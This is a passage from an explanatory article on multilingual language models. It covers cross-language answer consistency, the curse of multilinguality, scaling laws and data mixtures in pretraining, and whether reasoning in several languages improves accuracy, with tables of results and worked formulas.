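| ChatGPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Copilot | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
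| Gemini | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Only Microsoft's Copilot gave answers that matched those of speakers of both languages. It used the same GPT-4o model as ChatGPT, so Mizumoto and colleagues suspect that the two companies trained it with different aims. An accident of training seems at least as likely. When the researchers replaced skiing with swimming, Copilot's answers no longer matched those of Japanese speakers. When they pointed out that its answers differed between languages, it replied that they were inconsistent instead of explaining that both could be right.

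Developers therefore have to choose between two reasonable standards. One is that a model should give the same answer to the same question in every language. Otherwise bilingual users will see apparent contradictions, and a claim the model learns in one language may be false when it repeats it in another. The other is that a model should use words as their speakers do. Developers already judge translations by human usage, and a model that denies in Japanese that the reader of textbooks knows how to ski is misusing the word by the standards of most Japanese speakers.

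Mizumoto and colleagues found that the two consistent chatbots agreed with English speakers about skiing but with Japanese speakers about singing. These chatbots' answers don't support the researchers' worry that, because English dominates the training data, a single concept for all languages would in practice be the English one.

The English "no" and the Japanese "yes" contradict each other only if the two questions mean the same thing. They don't if the Japanese question is closer to "Does this person know how one ought to ski?" Mizumoto and colleagues accept that a translator could sometimes choose other words to preserve the truth of a particular sentence, but they maintain that the two expressions are the normal translations of each other, and DeepL and ChatGPT do translate them that way. A model could still answer each question as its speakers understand it and explain the difference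 to anyone who compares the answers. Both answers could rest on the same facts, because speakers of both languages agree that the person has read about skiing but never tried it.

This solution works for the meanings of words but not for disagreements about values. Piper argues that a model should say in every language that a daughter deserves an education as much as a son does, even where many speakers disagree. It is also sometimes unclear which speakers a model should follow. Lu Doris Zhang, who co-wrote the study of GPT and ERNIE, told MIT Sloan that English is widely spoken in Singapore and Malaysia, where people tend to be less individualistic than in the United States. Most English training text comes from countries like the United States, so a model that answers "as English speakers do" may not answer as Singaporeans would.

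## Does adding languages to pretraining help or hurt?

Suppose a developer who has been training models on English adds Japanese, Swahili and forty other languages to the pretraining mixture. If the new model's English is as good as before, the other languages have done no harm. To support the view that variety makes models more capable, its English would have to be better than if the developer had added the same amount of English instead. There is now a good deal of evidence about harm, though far less about improvement, and researchers' conclusions about harm have become less negative since 2023.

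### The curse of multilinguality

In 2020, Alexis Conneau and colleagues, who built the encoder XLM-R, reported that adding languages to a model of fixed size improved performance at first, especially for languages with little text, and then reduced it. They called this the curse of multilinguality. The usual explanation is the competition for capacity described earlier. According to *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), the curse arises because each language needs some parameters of its own, and it affects small models most.

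Words and grammar clearly take up space in a model, but it is less obvious whether concepts do. In *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) proved that the length of embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages to meet two conditions. Within each language, the similarities between concepts must have the same order as in a reference space, and every word must be closer to its translations than to any word for something else.

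Part of the proof is a simple construction. Take the list $z_c$ for a concept, scaled to length 1, and append a short list $u_\ell$ of length $r$ that depends only on the language:

$$x_{c,\ell}=\frac{z_c\oplus u_\ell}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that one list follows the other. The cosine between two concepts in the same language is then

$$\cos(x_{c,\ell},x_{c',\ell})=\frac{\cos(z_c,z_{c'})+r^2}{1+r^2}$$

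With $r=1$, a cosine of 0.6 becomes 0.8 and a cosine of 0.2 becomes 0.6. This happens in every language, so the order of the cosines stays the same. The appended lists only have to differ slightly from one another, and the number of lists that can do so grows exponentially with their length. Thirty extra numbers are enough for 7,000 languages, and even the smaller Llama model that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied has lists of 3,072 numbers.

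The proof assumes that all languages have the same semantic structure. In the earlier breakdown of a hidden state, this means setting the part specific to one concept in one language to zero. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that languages with their own concepts, or with different relations between concepts, would need more dimensions. So shared concepts are unlikely to use up a model's capacity. Words, grammar and any distinctions that only some languages make are more likely to do so.

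### Ten thousand small models

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the effect of adding languages to pretraining in 252 languages. They trained 1,989 models on a single language and 8,454 on several, all with at most 45 million parameters. Each multilingual model was trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of a target language, plus text in ten other languages. The researchers worked out how much text in the target language alone would have given the same prediction loss.

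In the largest of these models, adding a billion tokens from similar languages helped languages with little text and hurt languages with a lot. A language with 1 million tokens of its own did as well as if it had 22% more. A language with 1 billion tokens did as badly as if it had lost 63% of them, or 88% in the smallest models. For languages with little text, the largest gain (33%) came from adding 100 million tokens instead of a billion.

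Similarity in grammar mattered more than shared vocabulary. For low-resource languages with 100 million added tokens, the grammatical similarity of the added languages explained 24.2% of the variation in results. Including geography and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. For high-resource languages, however, adding similar languages hurt results slightly more than adding dissimilar ones.

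The models trained on a billion tokens of their target language saw all of that text, so seeing less of it can't explain the damage. Limited capacity is a better explanation, especially as the damage was smaller in larger models. Chang and colleagues also ruled out tokenization, which can suffer when many languages share a vocabulary, by giving each target language its own fixed tokenizer. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read text as images and so have no tokens. With the amount of text per language held constant, adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and English performance fell below that of an English-only model. A larger multilingual model recovered these losses.

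Models with 45 million parameters are tiny by today's standards, though. Chang and colleagues also measured only how well the models predicted text, and they note that the effects on reasoning may be different.

### A scaling law for many languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied much larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in 774 training runs. From these they fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Their main law starts from the standard form:

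$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that remains however good the model is, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss due to limited size, and it shrinks as the number of parameters $N$ grows. The third is the loss due to limited data. The researchers estimated $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the runs. What is new is the effective amount of data, $D_{\text{eff}}$, which gives text in other languages a weight:

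$$D_{\text{eff}}=S(D_t)+\sum_i \tau_i\,S(D_i)+\tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

Here $D_t$ is the amount of text in the target language, $D_i$ is the amount in each of three other languages that have their own weights, and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the amount of all other text. Each weight $\tau$ is how much a token in another language helps compared with a token in the target language. The function $S$ counts text fully on the first pass and less on each later pass.

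In a made-up example, a model learns from 10 billion tokens of Swahili, 100 billion of English and 200 billion of other languages, all without repetition. If English has a weight of 0.1 for predicting Swahili and the other languages have a weight of 0.02, the data is equivalent to 10 + 10 + 4 = 24 billion tokens of Swahili.

The law explained 82% of the variation in results for new mixtures when individual languages had their own weights, compared with 66% when all the other languages shared one weight. The choice of added languages therefore matters, as well as the amount of text.

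### Which languages help which

To measure this, Longpre and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on two languages in equal parts. If a model trained only on the target language needs $d$ tokens to reach a certain loss, and the bilingual model needs $d_{\text{bi}}$ tokens in total, the transfer score is

$$\frac{2d-d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

In the experiment, $d$ was 42 billion tokens. If a bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half in each language, it has trained on 42 billion in the target language, so the second language has made no difference and the score is 0. If it needs only 42 billion in total, again split evenly, each token in the second language has helped as much as one in the target language, and the score is 1.

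The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts. At −0.23, the bilingual model needed about 94 billion tokens, with 47 billion in the target language, where a monolingual model needed 42 billion. The second language therefore usually hindered training slightly. But closely related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, or Swedish and Norwegian, helped one another. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11).

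Most of the scores are estimates, because the researchers trained bilingual models only for pairs drawn from ten languages. They predicted the other scores from how further training on one language changed a model's loss in the others.

The importance of script seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that vocabulary hardly matters. But Longpre and colleagues compared scripts and language families, not grammar, so the two studies tested different things. A common script also lets languages share tokens. In the pixel models, which have no tokens, adding languages in a familiar script did as much harm as adding new scripts, which suggests that shared tokens account for much of the advantage of a common script.

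### How much larger must the model be?

A second law in the study includes the number of languages, $K$, and assumes that each has the same amount of text, $D_t$:

$$L=E+K^{\phi}\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+K^{\psi}\,\frac{B}{D_t^{\,\beta}}$$

$E$ is again the unavoidable loss. The exponent $\phi$ describes how strongly languages compete for capacity, and $\psi$ describes whether they make one another's text more or less useful. Longpre and colleagues estimate $\phi=0.11$ and $\psi=-0.04$. Quadrupling $K$ therefore multiplies the loss due to limited size by $4^{0.11}\approx1.16$ and the loss due to limited data by $4^{-0.04}\approx0.95$.

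The net effect depends on how much of a model's loss comes from its limited size and how much from limited data. If size accounts for 0.2 of the loss and data for 0.8, quadrupling the number of languages lowers the loss by 0.01. If the figures are reversed, the loss rises by 0.12. The law thus predicts that adding languages hurts small models with plenty of text and helps large models with little, which fits the opposite results that Chang and colleagues found for high-resource and low-resource languages.

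It also implies that a developer who multiplies the number of languages by $r$ can keep the loss in each language constant with the least compute by multiplying the model's size by $r^{\phi/\alpha}$ and the total text by $r^{1+\psi/\beta}$. For four times as many languages, Longpre and colleagues calculate that the model needs to be 1.4 times as large and trained on 2.74 times as much text, which implies exponents of about 0.24 and 0.73. This table applies these exponents to a model that starts with 2 billion parameters, 10 languages and 100 billion tokens.

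| Languages | Parameters (billions) | Total tokens (billions) | Tokens per language (billions) | Computation compared with 10 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 100 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 166 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 274 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 454 | 5.7 | 7.5 |

A model trained on 40 languages needs 32% less text per language than one trained on 10, because each language benefits from the others. Training it takes 3.8 times as much computation, slightly less than the 4 times needed to train four separate models on ten languages each. By this estimate, the curse of multilinguality is mild for a developer who can afford a larger model.

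The estimate is for an average language, though, and the experiments behind it used at most 50 languages. English lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, probably because English data helps with other languages more than their data helps with English.

In another experiment, Longpre and colleagues took a model already trained on about 420 languages and continued training it on just one. At first it predicted text in that language better than a model trained on the language from scratch, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why.

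### What is held constant

Studies can reach opposite conclusions about the same languages because they hold different things constant. As a made-up example, suppose that each doubling of English data lowers a model's English loss by 0.10, and that a token in another language lowers that loss as much as a tenth of an English token would.

| Training text | Worth as much as | English loss |
|---|---|---|
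| 100 billion tokens of English | 100 billion | 2.60 |
| 50 billion of English, 50 billion of other languages | 55 billion | 2.69 |
| 100 billion of English, 100 billion of other languages | 110 billion | 2.59 |
| 200 billion tokens of English | 200 billion | 2.50 |

Adding other languages to pretraining can help a model's English slightly, but replacing English text with them hurts it. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of English has an English loss of 2.60. If other languages replace some of those tokens, the loss rises to 2.69. If they are added to the 100 billion tokens of English, it falls to 2.59, whereas adding another 100 billion tokens of English would lower it to 2.50.

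In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, keeping English at 40 billion while increasing the number of languages from 25 to 400. They tried two ways of dividing the other 60 billion tokens among the languages. One followed the natural distribution, in which a language's share depends on how much text it has on the web. The other used temperature sampling, a common method that gives languages with little text a larger share.

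| Languages | English loss, natural distribution | English loss, temperature sampling | English benchmarks, natural distribution | English benchmarks, temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4% | 43.8% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1% | 42.4% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Going from 25 to 400 languages left the English loss unchanged with the natural distribution and raised it by 0.032 with temperature sampling. Benchmark scores within each column changed by less than the margin of error of about 1.9 points. So the number of languages made little difference to English. But every model in the table also trained on 60 billion tokens of other languages, so the table doesn't show how they compare in English with a model trained on the 40 billion English tokens alone.

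The largest difference in the table is between the two sets of benchmark scores. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from German and French, which have a larger share in the natural distribution. This is hard to reconcile with the losses for 25 languages, where the model with temperature sampling predicted English very slightly better but scored 7 points lower. If the gap replicates, the choice of other languages can affect how a model performs in English without affecting how well it predicts English text.

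Chang and colleagues also held the target language constant, but they found serious harm. The most likely reason for the different result is model size, since 3 billion parameters is more than 60 times as many as 45 million.

In small experiments by Bafna and colleagues, whether adding languages hurt performance often depended on the experimental setup. They trained four-layer encoders on up to 100 languages and varied whether the total amount of text was fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether languages had equal or realistic shares, and whether the test covered all the languages or always the same ten. Performance fell steadily as languages were added in four of the eight combinations. In the other four, the tested languages generally kept most of their text.

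These experiments measured semantic structure directly, by counting how many of a text's 20 nearest neighbours matched those in a strong English model. This treats the English model's arrangement as correct, so if another language connects concepts differently, a model that represents those connections faithfully would score lower.

### Too little capacity or too much bad text?

Foroutan and colleagues blame the remaining losses on models' limited capacity to absorb text of any kind and on temperature sampling, which repeats the often noisy text from very small languages. In *ÜberWeb*, Carranza, Mentzer and colleagues (2026) argue that many reported losses come from poor data that developers could fix, rather than from a basic limit on capacity. They work for DatologyAI, which sells data curation and stands to gain if they are right.

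Their main evidence comes from the bilingual models, which had 3 billion parameters and trained on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. Better English text raised scores in the other language in 12 of the 13 cases, by an average of 3.9% relative to the original score. The gains were larger for Spanish, French and German (8.6%) than for Hindi and Arabic (3.9%). Improving the text in both languages raised the non-English scores by 16.9%. Better non-English text raised English scores by only 1.2%, about half a point for a model that scores 45%.

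These experiments show that data quality matters, including across languages. They don't rule out that capacity matters too, because Carranza and colleagues never varied the number of languages while keeping quality constant. "Quality" here includes both removing bad documents and rewriting documents with a language model, and rewriting could add information that the original text lacked.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of capacity. In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain several networks, called experts, and each token passes through only some of them (in this study, one). Adding experts lets a model store more with hardly any extra computation per token. The researchers trained some models on 12 languages and others on 200, then compared their loss in the same 12 languages after the models had seen equal amounts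 of text in each.

| Experts per layer | Extra loss from training on 200 languages instead of 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.065 |
| 16 | 0.032 |
| 32 | 0.014 |

With 32 experts, the penalty was 83% smaller than with one. When the researchers repeated the comparison for one model size with three random seeds, the reductions were 84%, 83% and 66%. All the models drew on the same collection of text, so its quality can't explain why the penalty shrank. Capacity matters, although noisy text may use up some of it.

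The effect of adding languages also depends on how long the model trains. In the largest models in this comparison, with 590 million parameters active for each token, training on 200 languages gave a lower loss than training on 12 at first, but a higher loss later. The law from *ATLAS* would predict this, since a model is short of data early in training and short of capacity later.

An average can also hide harm to particular languages. When Dag and colleagues went from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to bring the average loss on the original 50 back to its earlier level. At that point, 32 of the 50 still had higher loss than before. Returning every one to its earlier level took up to 2.32 times the computation.

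Lower loss did not always bring a matching gain in accuracy. Extra experts improved scores on two tests of common-sense understanding, but by less with 200 languages than with 12, although the losses gave reason to expect a larger gain with 200.

Few experiments of this kind exist for much larger models. Carranza and colleagues point to Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters (13 billion active per token) that was trained on 17 trillion tokens, including their multilingual text. Their own smaller models used the same recipe, with 7.75% of the training text split among 13 languages, about 6 billion tokens each. Those models matched strong competitors with a quarter to a tenth of the computation. Trinity Large also does well in many languages for the computation it used. But nobody has reported training a second version without those languages, so we can't tell from its scores whether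 the added languages helped or hurt its English.

### Other languages or more English?

Even if other languages do no harm, they may not improve a model's reasoning or knowledge in English. To do so, they have to help English more than the same amount of additional English text would. On the transfer scale in *ATLAS*, a score of 0 means that a second language does no harm, and only a score above 1 means that it helps more than additional text in the target language. The average scores of −0.23 and −0.39 are far below 1.

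Foroutan and colleagues made the most direct comparison in a separate experiment with 30 languages. They held the total at 100 billion tokens and varied the share of English from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, English loss fell and English benchmark scores improved at both model sizes, 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters. English text therefore improved English performance more than the text it replaced. When they introduced the languages in different orders, the models that had seen the most English again had the lowest English loss.

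Foroutan and colleagues found that adding a mixture of two languages can help a model with other languages more than adding either one alone. They trained models on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally until they made up more than half of the text, after which Russian was slightly better. Combining the two gave the lowest loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English contributes a wide range of topics, while Russian contributes similar grammar and vocabulary. The amounts of text were equal, so the benefit came from variety, but it went to languages with much less text than English.

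The evidence against a benefit for English is still limited, and comes mainly from one set of experiments on models that are small by today's standards. The results are averaged over several benchmarks, which could hide gains on topics that other languages cover better. The models also had no post-training, so the experiments could not test long written reasoning. Dhaliwal and colleagues found that adding a second language in post-training slightly improved English mathematics, but they did not compare this with adding the same amount of English.

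The answer could also change when a developer runs out of new English text. Other languages then have to compete only with English that the model has already seen. In the law from *ATLAS*, the value of one more token after $p$ passes over the same text, compared with a new token, is

$$e^{-\lambda(p-1)}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. If $\lambda$ were 0.2, a repeated English token would be worth a tenth of a new one after about 12.5 passes. From then on, new text in a language whose tokens are worth more than a tenth of an English one would improve the model's English more than another pass. Developers are unlikely to reach that point with ordinary web pages, of which there are trillions of tokens in English. They could reach it much sooner with scarcer material, such as advanced mathematics.

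## Does thinking in several languages solve more problems?

Adding languages to pretraining rarely helps a model's English as much as adding more English would, but a model that has already learned many languages might still benefit from using them. If it can solve some problems in Korean that it can't solve in English, then trying each problem in several languages should solve more problems than trying each one the same number of times in English. The number of tries has to be equal because language models choose words partly at random, so a second try in English can also succeed after the first fails.

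### Seventeen languages against seventeen attempts in English

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, using three models of 70 to 72 billion parameters. They tested the models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options, and MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems. Human translators had put both sets into 17 languages. Each model attempted every problem once in each language. It also attempted the English version repeatedly with different random seeds, as well as English paraphrases.

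The researchers scored the attempts in two ways. Acc@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right, whether or not anyone could tell which. Majority voting takes the most common answer and checks whether it is right. This table gives the percentages for GPQA with four attempts, averaged over all possible sets of four.

| Model | Acc@4, repeated English | Acc@4, paraphrased English | Acc@4, four languages | Vote, repeated English | Vote, paraphrased English | Vote, four languages |
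|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

Answering in four languages gave every model its highest Acc@4, the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts. With 17 attempts, the lead over English grew to about 8 points, and at least one answer was right for roughly 90% of the questions. But a user needs one answer, and choosing it by a vote among answers in four languages was less accurate than a vote among four answers in English.

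### How well guessing would do

Acc@k is a generous measure when there are only four options. A blind guess is wrong three times out of four, so the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ independent guesses is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

Blind guessing would give at least one correct answer 68.4% of the time with 4 guesses and 99.2% of the time with 17. By this measure, it does better than Qwen2.5-72B did with four attempts in English, and better than the models did with 17 languages.

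Acc@k can rise just because a model's answers become more scattered. Suppose a model reliably answers 22% of the questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on the rest. A single attempt is right 22 + 78/4 = 41.5% of the time, which is also Qwen's average over sets of four languages. If the model repeats the same guess in every attempt, Acc@4 is 41.5% too. If it guesses afresh each time, at least one of its four guesses is right 68.4% of the time, so Acc@4 is 22 + 78 × 0.684 = 75.3%, even though the model still reliably answers only 22% of the questions. Qwen's actual Acc@4 of 70.0% is lower than that, so greater scatter could explain its whole advantage over English. Qwen was doing more than guessing, though, because voting among its four languages raised its accuracy from 41.5% to 51.7%, and voting among random guesses would not have raised it.

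### Mathematics without answer options

MGSM is a fairer test because the model has to work out a number, which it is very unlikely to guess correctly.

| Model | Attempts | Single attempt | Acc@4 | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Repeated English | 92.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Paraphrased English | 89.9 | 94.6 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Four languages | 84.7 | 95.8 | 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Repeated English | 91.7 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
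| Llama 3.1 70B | Paraphrased English | 88.9 | 94.8 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Four languages | 86.5 | 96.9 | 92.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Repeated English | 93.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Paraphrased English | 90.0 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Four languages | 86.4 | 97.8 | 92.6 |

Using four languages again gave the highest Acc@4, beating the better of the two English methods by 1.2 to 2.1 points, or three to five problems out of 250. Its single attempts were nevertheless 5 to 8 points less accurate than those in repeated English. Other languages therefore lead to some right answers that these English attempts missed.

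However, the repeated attempts in English were nearly identical. Four attempts by Qwen included a right answer only 1.3 points more often than a single attempt did. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, would have made the attempts more varied. None of the methods Gao and colleagues compared did this, so adding randomness might have helped as much as adding languages.

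The difference is larger on harder problems. *ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 attempts in English with one attempt in each of 12 other languages, using three Qwen3 models and three sets of mathematics problems. The models solved more problems in the other languages in eight of the nine comparisons. For example, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 31 of 100 olympiad-style problems in the other languages and 25 in English.

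Part of this gain may come from shorter reasoning. The researchers stopped every attempt after 4,096 tokens, and the English attempts on the olympiad problems averaged 4,085, so most must have reached the limit before finishing. Reasoning in the other languages was somewhat shorter, which would let more attempts finish. The models also ignored the requested language in about a quarter to a half of the attempts.

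### Picking the right answer

Voting loses much of the advantage of using several languages. If a model solves a problem only in Korean, three identical wrong answers in other languages will outvote the right one. For Qwen2.5-72B on GPQA, voting became less accurate as the number of languages grew.

Gao and colleagues tried two other ways to select an answer. In the first, the model chose the most suitable language for each question. Qwen chose English more than 99% of the time when it was an option. In the second, each model compared its own answers in pairs and picked the overall winner. This was usually less accurate than voting, partly because the models favoured certain languages. With no preference, each of four languages would win 25% of the time. Llama chose the Swahili answer 10.8% of the time when it was right and 15.0% when it was wrong. In another set of languages, Llama chose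 the English answer 54.3% of the time when it was right and 45.4% when it was wrong.

Voting looks more successful in *x1* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2026). On 30 difficult competition problems, Qwen3-32B was right 50.0% of the time with a vote among its answers in ten languages, compared with 26.7% for single attempts in English. But single attempts in Chinese, the best language, were right 46.7% of the time, so voting solved only about one more problem. The study doesn't include a vote among ten English attempts, which might have done as well.

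Selecting a correct answer is easy when a program can check each attempt, as it can for computer code and formal proofs. One success among many attempts is then enough, so a higher Acc@k is directly useful, whether it comes from new abilities or just from more varied attempts.

### Thinking in Hebrew and answering in English

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested whether the thinking language affects how varied a model's answers are. Their method separates the thinking language from the languages of the question and answer:

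1. The model receives an open-ended question in English.
2. The researchers begin its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", translated into a language such as Hebrew, and the model continues in that language.
3. When the reasoning ends, they insert an English phrase that makes the model answer in English.
4. They repeat this 15 times per question, and a classifier groups answers that are equivalent. The number of groups divided by 15 is the share of distinct answers.

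For Qwen3-8B, this share was 28.6% when it thought in English and averaged 36.0% across 14 other languages, or about 4.3 and 5.4 distinct answers out of 15. One attempt in each of the 15 languages raised the share to 43.7%. Quality, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, fell from 96.8 to 95.8 on a 100-point scale. It fell by 1.1 to 2.2 points in the other three models.

The four models gave more varied answers when they reasoned in languages whose hidden states were farther from those of English, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88. These correlations don't show that a more foreign arrangement of concepts leads to more varied ideas, because the distance doesn't measure how a language arranges concepts. Xu and Zhang averaged the hidden states over all words of the reasoning and all questions. In the earlier breakdown of a hidden state, such an average mainly keeps the part shared by all words of a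 language and loses the part specific to each concept.

The results for individual languages also count against this explanation. Thinking in Norwegian gave 39.7% distinct answers, while Chinese gave 29.0%, barely more than English, even though Norwegian is much closer to English in vocabulary and grammar. The amount of training text is a likelier cause, because Qwen comes from a Chinese company and was surely trained on far more Chinese than Norwegian. With less training text in a language, a model's predictions of the next word may be less certain, which would make its text more varied.

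Extra randomness can have the same effect. Mixing languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much variety as English at 2.0. The strongest evidence that languages add something more comes from a run with up to 200 attempts per question, where the lead of mixed languages over English, Chinese, Bulgarian or Hebrew alone kept growing. All used the same temperature, so the run doesn't show whether English at a higher temperature would have kept up, or how good its answers would have been.

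Mixing the languages a model thinks in also made its answers to multiple-choice questions about values more varied, as one might expect, since answers also differ when the prompt changes language. Qwen3-8B's score on a 100-point measure of variety rose from 40.0 to 59.0. Asking it in English for novel answers raised its score to 52.7, and for Qwen3-32B this gave a higher score than mixing languages (53.4 against 50.4). Choosing options at random would score highest, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents more people's values.

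### Switching languages while reasoning

Some models switch languages within a single solution without being asked. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found that QwQ-32B-Preview used both Chinese and English in 77.4% of its solutions to mathematics problems in Chinese, compared with 0.6% for problems in English. When they blocked English words so that the model had to reason in Chinese, its accuracy on 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points.

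They found the opposite for questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, where the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese. Li and colleagues point out that such problems appear mostly in Chinese training text. English therefore seems to help with types of problems the model has learned more about from English, and to hurt its performance on others.

Mixing languages may help less than the 5.6-point loss suggests. Blocking a model's preferred word forces it to use a less likely one, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone could reduce accuracy. Blocking a set of equally common Chinese words, so that the model had to use other Chinese words instead, would show how large that effect is.

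One of their examples does involve a difference in meaning. The model wrote the English word "undefined" in the middle of a Chinese sentence to describe the result of dividing by zero. The two usual Chinese terms are *wúyìyì*, which can also mean "meaningless", and *wèidìngyì*, which can suggest that no one has defined it yet. A model that can use either language can pick the term with the right meaning. But "undefined" is also a single token, while each Chinese term takes two. Other switches were to English names such as "Cauchy" or stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and these switches probably reflect what the model has read most often.

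Li and colleagues tested whether better-timed switches would help by training a small network to predict from the hidden states whether a switch would lead to a right answer. Following its predictions raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on the 500 problems and 2.9 on the Gaokao questions, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five random splits of the data. However, the network's score for picking good switches on new Gaokao questions was almost zero, so it is unclear why accuracy rose.

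In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on solutions to Korean problems, with the reasoning written in English, Korean or a mixture of the two. The mixed reasoning was mostly in English but kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They tested the models only in Korean.

| Model | Test | Trained to reason in English | Trained to reason in Korean | Trained on the mixture |
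|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Exam questions | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B | Exam questions | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

The mixture did best in five of the six rows. Son and colleagues explain that a model reasoning only in English often mistranslates the Korean question and gradually drifts away from it, while one reasoning only in Korean loses much of its skill at mathematics. The mixture keeps the wording of the question and the English reasoning. It is a good method for Korean, but its success doesn't suggest that Korean concepts improve mathematics, because the models that reasoned only in Korean were the worst at it.

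### Exploring in several languages during training

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem of selecting an answer, because the right answers are available during training. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful reasoning more probable. A common method called GRPO scores attempt $i$ relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

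Suppose the reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one of five attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful attempt scores 2 and each of the others −0.5. If all five fail, every attempt has the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. More varied attempts should therefore give it more to learn from, even if the variety is only random.

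The *ExpLang* method uses this idea to train Qwen3-4B. The model first learns to reason in 12 languages besides English. In the first quarter of reinforcement learning, it gets extra reward for using languages it has rarely chosen, and after that for using languages in which it reaches correct answers. One comparison model went through the same two stages with the same problems and the same amount of compute, but entirely in English. Another skipped the first stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, using slightly less compute.

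| Test, percentage correct | English only, both stages | English only, reinforcement learning alone | *ExpLang* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 91.4 | 91.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.4 | 30.8 | 31.9 |
| OlymMATH, easier problems | 23.2 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

This comparison is fair in terms of compute, but *ExpLang* beats the better English-only model by only 0.1, 1.1 and 0.8 points on the three tests. When Gao and colleagues varied a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, *ExpLang*'s scores moved by up to 0.7, 1.7 and 0.9 points, so its advantage is no larger than the effect of an incidental setting. The 4,096-token cap also applied here, and *ExpLang* used the fewest tokens on all three tests, so it may have finished more of its solutions.

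*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with polyGRPO, a method in which the model answers each problem five times, once in a language it chooses and four times in randomly chosen languages. The main comparison uses the same mathematics problems in ten languages, but the model answers only in English. The table shows results on English questions for Qwen2.5-7B.

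| Test | Trained on English answers | Trained on answers in several languages |
|---|---|---|
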